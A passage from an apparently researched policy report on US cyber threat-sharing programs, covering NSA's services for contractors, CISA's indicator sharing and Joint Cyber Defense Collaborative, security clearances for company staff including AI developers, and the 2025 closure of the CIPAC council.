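Billions of blocked lookups could come from far fewer attacks, because malicious software often keeps trying to reach its controllers after a failure. A computer that tried once a minute would produce more than 500,000 blocked lookups in a year, so about 1,900 infected computers could account for a billion. The total will also grow as more companies join, even if none of them is safer. A more useful figure would be the number of infected computers that the filter helped contractors find and clean.

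The figures also don't separate NSA's contribution from the commercial lists that any company can buy. If the filter records which list identified each malicious site, NSA could count the sites identified only from its own intelligence. This would repeat Carnegie Mellon's comparison on a far larger scale and with smaller companies, and NSA wouldn't have to name any site. If such sites were a small share of the total, that would suggest the Defense Department could get much of the benefit by paying for commercial filtering without NSA's help. The service would still have some use, since a small firm might never have bought a filter.

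Neither GAO nor the Defense Department's inspector general appears to have published an evaluation of the center. The closest is the inspector general's audit of how four parts of the department, including NSA, carried out the 2015 sharing act. MeriTalk's *DoD IG Chides Agency on CISA Cyber Threat Sharing Steps* reported that the inspector general found all four had taken substantial steps but none had met every requirement. Two lacked agency-wide policies for sharing indicators, and the Cyber Crime Center did not always check clearances before sharing with people in the private sector. The audit assessed compliance with the law, not whether shared information made contractors safer.

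The evidence of benefit therefore comes almost entirely from NSA, its suppliers and its customers. The services plausibly help, since fixing exposed flaws and blocking known malicious sites are standard defenses and many small contractors had neither, but how much they help is unknown.

### The AI Security Center

NSA added an AI Security Center to the Collaboration Center in 2023. The menu on NSA's *Enduring Security Framework* page now lists it as the Super Intelligence Security Center, alongside the services for defense contractors. The new name suggests more attention to the most advanced models, but the menu doesn't describe the center's work. NSA's new mission center for AI could change the security center's role.

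Its best-known early work was public guidance. In April 2024 it joined CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries in advising organizations on how to run AI systems securely. The advice was mainly for organizations using systems built by others, such as a contractor installing a commercial model on its own network. It covered some problems that also matter to AI developers, including the theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

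There is much less public evidence of direct work with developers. NSA does not appear to have published how many AI companies the center works with, what intelligence it has given them or whether any company changed its defenses as a result. Some of that work may be classified, as the executive forum's work was for years.

AI companies can also use the Collaboration Center's ordinary services if they belong to the defense supply chain. Infosecurity Magazine's examples of contractors include companies whose models the Defense Department is adopting. A small AI supplier could benefit from filtering and scanning just as a small parts maker could. A frontier developer with a defense contract should qualify too, but it probably has a capable security team and already knows most of the common threats, as the large contractors did in 2011. It would probably gain more from a specific warning that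 a foreign government was trying to steal its model weights, with details of how.

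## Automated Indicator Sharing and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA runs two programs that exchange threat information with companies. Automated Indicator Sharing passes indicators between computers, sometimes millions a year, and is free to any organization that signs its terms. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative puts analysts from a few hundred selected organizations in touch with each other and with government officials. The DHS inspector general has audited the automated program repeatedly, while most of the evidence about the collaborative comes from its members, CISA's advisers and journalists.

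### How an indicator travels through the automated system

DHS launched Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 under the 2015 sharing act. It carries only unclassified material. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022) describes the process. Suppose a bank traces a malicious email to a particular internet address:

1. The bank's software puts the address into a standard format that other security tools can read, and sends it to CISA.
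2. A program checks the submission for personal information, such as the name of the employee who received the email. If it flags anything, a CISA analyst deletes whatever does not relate directly to the threat.
3. CISA can attach a score showing whether other sources corroborate the indicator.
4. CISA removes the bank's name and sends the indicator to participants through one or more of three collections. One is for federal agencies, one is for all participants, and a much smaller one is for outside organizations that have signed a separate agreement.
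5. Each participant's own tools can then search for the address or block it.

CISA also adds indicators from classified sources after removing the sensitive details, so a recipient may learn that an address is dangerous without learning why. ISACs and some commercial security products pass the indicators on to organizations that are not connected directly.

The score, which CISA introduced in March 2022, helps participants avoid false alarms, but it may also steer them toward threats they already know about. If several sources can confirm an indicator, a well-equipped company may already have it. A company that acts only on high scores could miss warnings it would not have received elsewhere.

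### What the participation and sharing figures measure

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures, based on CISA's data.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
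| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

The number of indicators fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, which covers the inspector general's 2024 audit, attributes the agency's departure to unspecified security concerns about moving data out of its system. Neither the inspector general nor CISA named the agency.

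Companies lost far fewer indicators than the drop in the total suggests, because almost all of the drop was in the federal collection. That collection shrank from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Subtracting those figures from the totals leaves about 404,000 indicators in 2021 and 396,000 in 2022 in the other two collections, which were available to companies.

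The recovery in 2024 is just as misleading. A private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and passes on its customers' data supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one, or about 4.4 million indicators to each. CISA's total adds the collections together, so it probably counts most of this company's indicators twice. Without the company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

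Even the 2020 peak is uncertain. In the 2022 audit, the inspector general could not verify CISA's counts for 2019 and 2020. In 2018, a staff shortage had led CISA to shut down the dashboard that produced such counts, and its employees had to ask a contractor to query the system. They also showed the auditors two conflicting diagrams of how data moved through the archive.

The fall in participation is better evidence of trouble, because it involved many organizations. The 2024 audit attributed it to CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit or keep contributors. CISA had stopped promoting the program in May 2022 without explanation, and it abandoned a planned online marketplace that would have advertised it. One major organization discovered the program only through its own research. But the pause cannot explain the steepest drop, because participation had already halved between 2020 and 2021.

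### Complaints about missing context

For the 2022 audit, the inspector general interviewed three federal agencies and five outside organizations that used the program. They generally said its indicators were not consistently useful, and that most lacked the context needed to decide what to do. A separate review by the intelligence agencies' inspector general found that much of the data lacked any explanation of why an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant. Attackers move between addresses, so a company that blocks an old one may cut off a legitimate business.

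Participants also complained of false positives, some of which were items already known to be harmless. CISA improved its list of safe items to keep them out of the feed. The auditors attributed the poor quality partly to the system's limited data fields and CISA's shortage of staff. Many small companies and agencies could write an email about an attack but could not contribute, because they lacked the staff and tools to convert it into the required format.

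CISA agreed with all the recommendations in the 2022 audit. Its March 2022 upgrade added fields for context as well as the score. But when the inspector general asked for a reliable way to count indicators, CISA cited the new score, which does not count them, and the auditors rejected that answer.

Participants still had complaints after the upgrade. By the 2025 audit, they were telling CISA that the volume of indicators bothered them less than the difficulty of finding the ones relevant to their sector. Some of their security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, so some participants preferred smaller feeds tailored to their industry. Companies had made a similar complaint to GAO in 2010.

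For that review, the auditors asked 135 participants for their views of the program, and only ten replied, all of them private organizations. Those the auditors interviewed called the program useful and effective. Their answers are weak evidence of what typical users think, because the response rate was 7 percent and organizations that had lost interest were probably among the least likely to answer.

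### Whether the automated program will continue

At the time of the 2024 audit, CISA could not say what the program cost. It had spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, but had not recorded how much of that went to the program. A year after the audit, it put the average operating cost at $1 million a month. That is about $114,000 a year for each of the 105 direct participants, although the indicators also reach others through ISACs.

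In September 2025, CISA told the DHS Office of Inspector General that it had no near-term plan to end the program. It promised to evaluate the program's costs and benefits by June 30, 2026, but does not appear to have published the result. In the longer term, it planned to merge the program into a new platform that would also carry commercial threat data. The program's legal basis remains unsettled. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that infrastructure associations were asking Congress in November to renew the 2015 sharing act for ten years.

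In December 2023, CISA closed the classified equivalent, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which grew out of the 2011 pilot with defense contractors. The program shared 13,163 classified indicators with outside organizations in 2020 but only 2,315 in its final year. CISA concluded that using them cost more in technology and staff "than any assumed successes warranted". This fits Carnegie Mellon's findings about the pilot. The word "assumed" suggests that CISA had not measured the successes.

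### The collaborative's members and methods

CISA launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021, after attacks on a major gas pipeline, hospitals and Microsoft mail servers. According to PubKGroup's *CISA Launches New Public-Private Defense Collaborative*, the collaborative's first industry partners included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AT&T, Verizon and the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies like these run much of the internet or investigate break-ins for thousands of customers, so a small group of them can see a large share of attacks. Defense Daily's *CISA Expands Public-Private Cyber Effort To Include Industrial Control Systems* reports that CISA soon added firms that make or protect industrial equipment, such as Honeywell and Dragos.

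By May 2024 the collaborative had 321 partners from 12 of the 16 sectors, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). Dams, emergency services, government facilities and nuclear power had no direct representation, though the committee noted that partners served customers in every sector.

Analysts at member companies send tips to CISA through a shared Slack channel, and CISA can use them to warn a likely victim or write a public alert. The collaborative also does slower work, including a defense plan for remote management software and, in January 2025, a playbook for AI incidents. CISA's *JCDC FAQs* states that participation does not affect a company's chances of winning federal contracts, so the collaborative lacks the commercial incentive that NSA's center offers.

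#### Log4j, Ukraine and later campaigns

The collaborative was four months old when attackers began exploiting Log4Shell, the flaw in Log4j software. The advisory committee credited the collaborative with "substantial value" in the response, and The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria* also noted praise for this work. Neither these sources nor GAO's account of the response shows whether the help led anyone to block attacks sooner.

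The committee's best evidence that information flowed usefully comes from Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. People who briefed the committee said intelligence moved in both directions in near-real time, and they called the effort a model to build on. Both emergencies gave companies and officials an urgent common problem, and many of them would have contacted each other without the collaborative. It may still have saved them time by setting up the channel beforehand.

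CISA later used the collaborative against a Chinese campaign to break into American infrastructure. In 2025, Cybersecurity Dive described the collaborative as the "tip of the spear" in the agency's effort to find out how far the intruders had got. The full results of that effort are not public.

Participants have also praised the program in more general terms. Amit Yoran, who led the security firm Tenable, told Inside Cybersecurity that it was "a meaningful step forward" and included a broad mix of infrastructure companies and security specialists. In June 2022 several business and security groups asked CISA to expand the program's "reach and impact", according to Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Groups Push US to Boost Collaboration on Hacks* (2022). Their request suggests they found it useful. In February 2024, two and a half years after the collaborative began, an official at the Department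 of Veterans Affairs still thought it was "in its infancy", MeriTalk reported.

### Members who stopped contributing

That same month, five outside security professionals told Politico that they and many colleagues had stopped contributing to the collaborative or had sharply cut back. One of them, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, said it had "been dead for a while now". Three months later, the collaborative's official list still had 321 partners. Politico's *Washington recruited private hackers for help. Far-right pressure is pushing them away* gives two main explanations.

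Some contributors feared that political attacks on CISA would spread to them. Conservatives had accused the agency of censorship because it forwarded election officials' tips about online hoaxes to social media companies, though the collaborative had no role in that work. In December 2023 the founders of the CTI-League, a volunteer group that had helped CISA protect hospitals, received death threats, and members said CISA offered them no support. An executive at one intelligence firm responded by scaling back a deal to give CISA data on ransomware, though the firm kept sharing the data with other agencies.

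Other complaints concerned how CISA ran the program. One analyst said the agency took months to pass on a tip about an imminent ransomware attack, by which time the attackers had struck. Politico could not confirm this because the analyst would not name the victim or give dates. Everyone Politico interviewed said the collaborative had too few technical staff, and a former CISA official put the number at about a dozen out of roughly 200. Members could therefore send useful tips to people who could not analyze them.

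Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, replied that the agency had seen no significant drop in participation and that technical experts from elsewhere in CISA regularly helped. Both accounts could be true if a few very active analysts left while most companies stayed on the list. Interviews with five people chosen by a reporter, some of them anonymous, can't establish how common the problem was. CISA could have answered them with monthly counts of tips and contributors, but the article includes none.

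#### The advisory committee's recommendations

CISA's advisory committee considered the same subject in June 2024. Its members were security executives and former officials, and CISA had set the questions, so the committee was unlikely to be hostile. It voted unanimously to recommend that the collaborative focus on active and potential incidents instead of policy, explain its membership rules, and keep a list of who had which skills.

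FAS's *Building Regional Cyber Coalitions* describes the entry requirements as vague and says they appear to favor established companies. Unclear rules may also discourage existing members from sharing, since they have to judge whether competitors or strangers will see the information.

The committee wanted clear criteria within 60 days. In October, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, accepted all three recommendations in her *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024* (Easterly, 2024). More than three years after it had started recruiting members, the agency was still studying how it selected them. It had also begun sending partners a monthly summary of its work and planned to group them by expertise so that it could send each request to the people best able to help.

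Easterly had already conceded one of the members' main complaints at the June meeting, when she said the government needed to add value every time it dealt with companies, "which has not always been the case". Ma (2024), of the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wanted Congress to fund a stronger exchange in which CISA and NSA would combine classified and unclassified data into intelligence for each sector. That would give companies more in return for their tips if the intelligence was new to them.

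### The effect of CISA's staff losses

The collaborative depended on contractors for much of its daily work, from arranging meetings to managing contacts with other agencies. In July 2025 DHS failed to renew the collaborative's main support contract in time. The number of contractors fell from more than 100 to 10, one person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. Politico had reported a staff of roughly 200, which may have included many of these contractors, since the collaborative had few federal employees. CISA said it was taking steps to prevent any effect on its mission but would not describe them.

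The rest of the agency was shrinking too. Employees told Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that the Cybersecurity Division, CISA's largest, had fallen from about 1,100 people to between 800 and 850. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce by early 2026. The cuts also weakened the help from other parts of the agency that Goldstein had cited when defending the collaborative.

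ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* quotes a corporate source who said it was no longer clear who was there when an organization wanted to contact CISA. An industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) made much the same point and added that the remaining employees seemed to have less freedom to work with companies. These are a few people's impressions, but they describe a plausible way for a program built on personal contacts to fail, since a company can stay a member for years after losing the one official it dealt with.

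In a four-year strategy, CISA promised to deepen its partnerships (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). But it had no visible role in the White House's latest AI security project (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

### Volume, trust and useful information

The number of indicators shared through the automated program was a poor guide to its usefulness. Most of the indicators disappeared when one agency left, though this changed little about what companies could get, and the total recovered because one company joined. At the 2020 peak, participants were already complaining that most of the indicators lacked context. A large automated feed can still help an organization that has no analysts, since its tools can block an address without anyone reviewing it, but such an organization is also the least able to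 notice when the feed is wrong.

Trust seems to matter more, including in the automated program, where it affects what contributors will send. The federal agency left because of security concerns, and others prefer to share only with fellow agencies. In the collaborative, analysts who trust each other can pass on an unconfirmed suspicion and answer questions about it, which adds the context that a bare indicator lacks. The exchanges over Ukraine reportedly worked this way in both directions.

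Trust is harder to replace than a data feed, but it is not enough without staff who can act on a tip. Automated Indicator Sharing can recover its volume when one large contributor joins. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative's analysts left because of political threats and management problems unrelated to the quality of their information, and CISA cannot bring them back by upgrading its software.

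### The missing evidence of a security gain

CISA has not shown that either program reduced attacks or losses. In 2020 the inspector general concluded that the information shared through Automated Indicator Sharing was not good enough to be effective against cyber threats. The later audits measured participation, quality and compliance with the law. CISA's *JCDC Success Stories* lists activities such as joint alerts, playbooks and faster updates to the public list of exploited flaws. Faster updates could help companies fix flaws sooner, but CISA would need to show that companies did so.

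CISA could test the automated program with Carnegie Mellon's method, which would need only a few dozen willing companies. The results would also show whether high-scoring indicators are the ones companies already have.

The most useful records for judging the collaborative would be the times when a tip arrived, when CISA warned the likely victim, and when the attack began. If warnings usually arrived before the attack, that would be good evidence of a benefit, especially where the victim had no other warning and kept the intruder out. The same records would show whether a months-long delay like the one described to Politico was an exception.

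## Security clearances for company executives and staff

Automated Indicator Sharing carries only unclassified material. If an intelligence agency won't declassify a warning, a company can normally receive it only through an employee with a security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information up to a certain level. Companies have complained for years that too few of their people have one. Even an executive with a clearance may not be allowed to explain a threat to the engineers who have to stop it.

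### How an employee gets access

Most people with clearances work for the government or its contractors. A power company's security chief usually works for neither, so DHS has a separate program for people who protect infrastructure. Under the process described in CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022), a federal official nominates the employee, and a senior official at the same agency approves the request. Nominees must belong to a sector coordinating council or similar association, or have a job protecting infrastructure, and they must need classified information for that work.

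CISA's security office then collects the nominee's Social Security number and other personal details, and the nominee completes a long online questionnaire. According to DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure*, this is Standard Form 86, which federal employees also use. Investigators check the answers. In the next step, adjudication, officials use the findings to decide whether to trust the person with classified information. Normally only US citizens are eligible.

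Someone with a clearance can see a piece of information at that level only if officials also decide that they need to know it. They must read or hear it in a room or on a computer system that the government has approved.

A company that wants to keep classified material on its own premises needs a facility clearance, which is separate from its employees' personal clearances. An agency or an existing contractor must sponsor the company, usually for a specific contract. Officials check whether foreigners own or control the business, and inspectors must approve any space where it will store classified material. A bank's security chief who has only a personal clearance can attend a classified briefing at a federal office but can't bring classified documents back to the bank.

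Even federal agencies sometimes lack suitably cleared space. CyberScoop reported that Justice Department officials told an inspector general they lacked the facility clearance needed to receive some threat information.

### The 2010 and 2015 orders

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) set common rules for clearing people outside the federal government, including state and local officials. GAO had reported a month earlier that DHS already had a process for clearing industry officials, even for top secret material, so the order standardized access more than it widened it. Under the order, an agency can sponsor someone up to the secret level, and higher only if it decides that the particular person needs it. Agencies must also accept each other's clearances, so an executive cleared by the Energy Department does not need a second investigation to attend a DHS briefing.

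In February 2013 Obama told DHS to speed up clearances for infrastructure companies' employees. His *Executive Order 13691* (2015) widened the system by letting DHS clear the staff and members of information sharing and analysis organizations, a category that is broader than ISACs and can include groups formed around a region or a single threat. The order also let DHS clear and inspect companies in its own infrastructure programs, while the Defense Department continued to oversee most contractors.

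DHS uses these powers in a program for sharing classified cyber information, which it says is commonly known as "the Hybrid". DHS handles much of the security administration that a defense contractor would have to do itself, which should make it easier for companies with no other classified work to take part.

#### How many people apply and how long they wait

The program is small. In 2022 CISA cut its estimate of clearance requests from 660 a year to 550, based on recent data. That averages about 34 a year for each of the 16 sectors, including some for state and local officials.

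CISA does not appear to publish how many applicants succeed, how long they wait or how many people now hold clearances. The last private-sector total in GAO's follow-up to its 2010 report was more than 1,300 secret-level clearances. The only time estimate in the 2022 notice is 10 minutes to complete the nomination form.

Facility clearances are slightly better documented. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the White House that getting one "can take a year or longer". OpenAI was arguing for a faster process, but its estimate is in line with the eight months that DHS could take to vet a company for Enhanced Cybersecurity Services.

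### From an intercepted message to a repair

Suppose NSA intercepts messages in which foreign hackers discuss breaking into a gas pipeline company through a flaw in its remote-access software. The messages name the company and give a date. Several people have to handle the warning before anyone can fix the flaw:

1. An NSA analyst writes a top secret report. NSA controls who sees it, because the hackers would change how they communicate if they learned that someone was listening. CISA wants to warn the company and has to ask NSA for permission. The request takes time, and NSA may agree only if CISA leaves out the date and the hackers' own words.
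2. CISA looks for someone to brief. The company's security chief has a clearance, but only at the secret level, so NSA has to prepare a less detailed version. The chief then travels to a federal building with an approved room. If the chief is on vacation and no colleague has a clearance, the warning waits.
3. Officials brief the chief, who has to leave phones outside and cannot take notes away. It is easy to misremember an internet address or a software version number. The chief may also not know which technical questions to ask.
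4. Back at the company, the engineers who run the software have no clearances, so the chief can't tell them what the hackers are planning. The chief could perhaps order an urgent update without giving a reason. But if the update means shutting down part of the control system, the engineers will want to know why it can't wait for scheduled maintenance.
5. NSA approves a tear line that identifies the flaw and the addresses the hackers use. Preparing it may take days, as DHS officials told GAO in 2010. The engineers can now search their network and make the repair.
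6. The engineers find a suspicious file and want to know whether these hackers have used it before. The chief can't ask that question over an ordinary phone if it would reveal what the briefing covered.

In this example, the chief's clearance gives the company early notice and perhaps time to bring in extra staff. But the engineers cannot look for the hackers until the tear line arrives, so receiving it sooner would help more than clearing another executive.

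The briefing would be worth more if the chief could act alone, for example by disconnecting the remote-access system until further notice.

The Obama administration's 2010 order also preserves an agency head's power to disclose classified information to someone without a clearance in an emergency, when that is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Officials could probably use this power to stop hackers from blowing up a pipeline, but they may be less willing to use it against the slow theft of a company's data, which is a more common aim of foreign intruders.

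### How much clearances limit sharing

Companies and agencies have both told GAO that classification makes it harder to share threat information, in the 2010 survey and again in the September 2023 review. In 2023, for example, Transportation Department officials told GAO that when some agencies hold classified briefings on particular threats, only companies with cleared staff can attend. That almost certainly excludes many small trucking firms and local transit agencies.

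Agencies also classify more than they need to, according to the inspector general's report that CyberScoop covered. Officials at the Commerce, Justice and Defense Departments said they had no way to move threat data from classified computer systems to unclassified ones, so they could not use it to protect ordinary networks. Clearing more company employees would not solve this, since the officials presumably had clearances themselves.

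All of this evidence comes from what people told GAO or an inspector general. Officials may find it easier to blame classification rules than their own slow decisions, and companies have no reason to ask for less information. Nobody appears to have counted the intrusions that succeeded because someone who needed a clearance didn't have one.

Clearances may well matter less than these complaints suggest. Large defense contractors already knew most of what was in NSA's classified signatures, and utilities could search for Havex with a public tool.

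In GAO's 2010 survey, 33 percent of respondents said they were getting the clearances they needed, but only 16 percent said they were getting useful classified information. Many people with clearances were apparently learning little from them. A clearance allows an agency to brief someone, but the agency must still have useful information and choose to share it.

The weakness in this argument is that companies can judge only the warnings they have seen, and agencies guard their best intelligence most closely. The BIOS warning, which led to a repair, was secret. Classified detail probably adds little to a list of malicious addresses, but classified evidence that a foreign government is about to attack a particular company might convince an executive to shut down a system or delay a product. If so, a company mainly needs clearances for a few people who can make expensive decisions quickly,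 plus one or two engineers who can tell them what is technically possible.

### Alternatives to clearing more people

Tear lines reach the most people, and an engineer can use one without special permission. But they leave out detail, and recipients may not trust a warning without an explanation. Agencies could reduce the delay by writing the tear line at the same time as the classified report, before anyone asks for it. No agency appears to have published how long its tear lines take or how often companies act on them.

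Another option is a one-time read-in, in which officials reveal a specific secret to someone who has not gone through the usual process. One precedent is the 2010 order, which lets state governors see classified information without a background investigation if they sign a nondisclosure agreement. Another is the Enduring Security Framework's one-day clearances. The BIOS repair that followed them is the strongest evidence for any of these alternatives, but it is only one case, and the executives were prominent and carefully chosen. Reading in a pipeline company's engineers would solve the problem in the example above, but it would also mean trusting more people whom nobody had investigated, any of whom could reveal the secret by accident.

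An ISAC could also employ analysts with clearances to read classified reports every day. They would know which software their members use, so they could ask an agency to release only a version number or an address from a report. Their requests would also show agencies what companies need. The 2015 order already allows DHS to clear such analysts. GAO has reported that outside organizations were working with DHS's operations center, but not whether their members received better or faster warnings as a result. The analysts would still need the agency to approve each release, and a week's delay would undo most of the benefit.

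Faster declassification would help companies that have no cleared staff and no ISAC. GAO reported in 2023 that CISA and other agencies planned to make it easier to declassify and distribute the harmless parts of indicators stored on classified systems, and it mentioned those plans again in a 2025 review. No figures on the results appear to be public.

A recent warning about encryption shows how much companies can do with public information. On December 2, 2026, NSA and several technology companies announced that at least one important encryption method was weaker than experts had believed. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, reports that Google and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, sped up their moves to stronger encryption in response. Because the announcement was public, neither company needed an employee with a clearance to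 understand it.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials and AI companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, but NSA went public sooner than even the companies expected. The announcement also caused a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. This warning was unusually suitable for publication because the problem affected nearly everyone. A public warning about one company's weakness could attract other attackers before the company had time to fix it.

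### What AI developers have asked for

AI companies began asking publicly for classified help in March 2025, when the White House invited proposals for its AI policy. Anthropic (2025) asked for classified and unclassified channels, similar to the ISACs, through which frontier developers and the intelligence agencies would exchange reports of ordinary hacking threats and of foreigners misusing AI models. It also wanted faster clearances for people in the industry.

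A week later, Lehane proposed that the government give AI companies classified intelligence about dangers such as Chinese economic espionage, as part of a voluntary partnership. OpenAI also asked for faster facility clearances, but the purpose was to let developers build custom models for national security agencies. Such a clearance could also make it easier for OpenAI to receive warnings, but the employees who work on a government contract may not be the ones who protect the company's model weights.

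Not everyone asked for clearances. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) asked agencies to coordinate and share information on national security risks, but did not mention clearances. The forum is an industry nonprofit whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the larger members already sold services to the government and probably had cleared staff, so they may have seen less need to ask.

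No public record shows that the government has since given AI developers a faster route to clearances or a permanent classified channel. In the encryption talks, sensitive information went from the companies to the government. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break codes. He does not say whether the companies' staff had clearances or whether NSA gave them any intelligence in return.

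#### Whether clearances would suit these companies

Clearances are harder to use at frontier developers because they recruit researchers from around the world, and those on work visas normally cannot get one. Immigrants who have become US citizens can, though having relatives abroad may lengthen the investigation. The developers do not appear to publish how many of their employees are citizens or hold clearances, or whether they have rooms approved for classified information, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the problem is at each company.

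There are so few frontier AI companies that clearing their most important people should be manageable. Clearing ten people at each of the forum's six members in 2025 would take 60 requests, about a ninth of the number CISA expected in a year. Clearing ten people at each of thousands of water utilities would overwhelm the program.

The developers are also hiring people who already know the system. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reported in November that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former intelligence officers should be easier to clear than most employees, and they would know what to ask an agency for. They would still face the pipeline chief's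 problem, because other people write the software that controls access to the model weights. A developer would probably benefit most from clearing some of those engineers too.

#### Clearances as a restriction

In December 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that NSA might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, The Jerusalem Post reported. They said the agency might also demand to see any important code-breaking results first, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at its request. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

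The government often requires clearances for company employees who do sensitive work for it, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government should decide "who sees what when" in this field.

The proposal would make a long-standing drawback of clearances much more serious. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info*, a comment on the 2010 order, that sharing secrets with cleared people also means withholding them from everyone else, and that some qualified people might prefer to go without a clearance. A utility executive who declines a clearance misses some briefings, but under a rule like the one NSA is considering, an AI researcher who declined one, or who was not a US citizen, might have to stop working on the subject. Those researchers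 could include some of the people who found the weaknesses.

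## The closure of the partnership advisory council in 2025 and its 2026 replacement

For 19 years CIPAC gave the sector councils a legal way to meet federal officials in private. DHS closed it in March 2025 and replaced it in July 2026, nearly 16 months later. If CIPAC mattered, joint meetings and information sharing should have declined during the gap. By most accounts they did, but CISA was also losing about a third of its staff, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the loss of CIPAC.

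### How DHS closed CIPAC

CIPAC was one of many advisory bodies that the new administration closed. On January 20, 2025, the acting DHS secretary ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. A month later, President Trump ordered White House aides to list committees the government could do without. DHS ended CIPAC and seven other bodies, including its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, effective March 7, and published the decision on March 13 in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

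The notice gives no reason specific to CIPAC. *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) quoted an explanation that CIPAC was one of eight committees that had "fulfilled its purpose". But DHS had renewed CIPAC's charter for two years the previous September, and CISA apparently still wanted it. The day after the notice, CISA officials told a cross-sector meeting that they planned to get "the same authorities through some other name", according to a source in *CISA considers options to rework critical infrastructure partnership structure* (Friedman, 2025).

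The administration later suggested that CIPAC was not flexible enough for modern threats. In CyberScoop's *Sources*, a January 2026 report, a former DHS official complained that every new council had needed its own charter. Cost was probably not a major reason for the closure, since DHS had budgeted only five full-time employees and $1.1 million a year for CIPAC.

### What CIPAC protected

DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022), which was in force until September 2024, exempts CIPAC's activities from the open-meeting law but does not give participants immunity from lawsuits, antitrust cases or regulators. Press reports and industry representatives nevertheless often say that CIPAC shielded companies from liability.

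The charter also left CIPAC's records open to public requests under the Freedom of Information Act, although the government could withhold trade secrets and some other material. A company that wanted firmer protection had to mark its information under a separate law, such as the one covering vulnerabilities that companies report to DHS.

CIPAC also covered fewer activities than its reputation suggests. CISA (2024) said that officials and companies needed it only for meetings meant to produce consensus advice for the government. Without it, officials could still brief companies, and companies could still meet among themselves.

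The former DHS official nevertheless told CyberScoop that executives had counted on CIPAC as a "liability shield" when they spoke to several agencies and companies at once. The official thought the 2015 sharing act protects only conversations between one company and the government. Executives may have meant a practical benefit rather than a legal one, since someone who wants to sue a company is less likely to hear about a weakness it admits in a closed meeting. CISA also sent a trained official to every meeting to enforce the rules, which may have reassured competitors nervous about talking to each other.

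Energy companies initially asked for protections closer to those in the charter. In March 2025, GPA Midstream (2025), a natural gas trade association, joined other energy groups in a letter asking the government to preserve the open-meeting exemptions. The groups did not ask for immunity from lawsuits in that letter.

Still, if a company's lawyers believed CIPAC protected it from liability, they would advise it to share less once CIPAC closed, even if they were wrong about the law.

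### What happened to meetings and sharing

The best evidence comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which in mid-2025 interviewed 14 representatives of the health care, water, energy and communications sectors, most of them anonymously. The table compares their accounts with CISA's rules on which activities needed CIPAC.

| Activity | Reported change by mid-2025 | Did it need CIPAC? |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas companies' spring meeting with the government | Industry canceled it | Yes |
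| Task force on technology supply chains | High-level meetings canceled every week | Yes |
| Communications companies' work with NSA on attacks by foreign governments | Frozen | Probably |
| Regular cybersecurity meetings between the health sector and its lead agency | Ended | Possibly |
| Threat briefings for water utilities | Less frequent, which EPA disputed | No |
| CISA and FBI alerts to the health sector | Slightly slower | No |
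| Monthly classified briefing for cleared industry officials | Continued | No |

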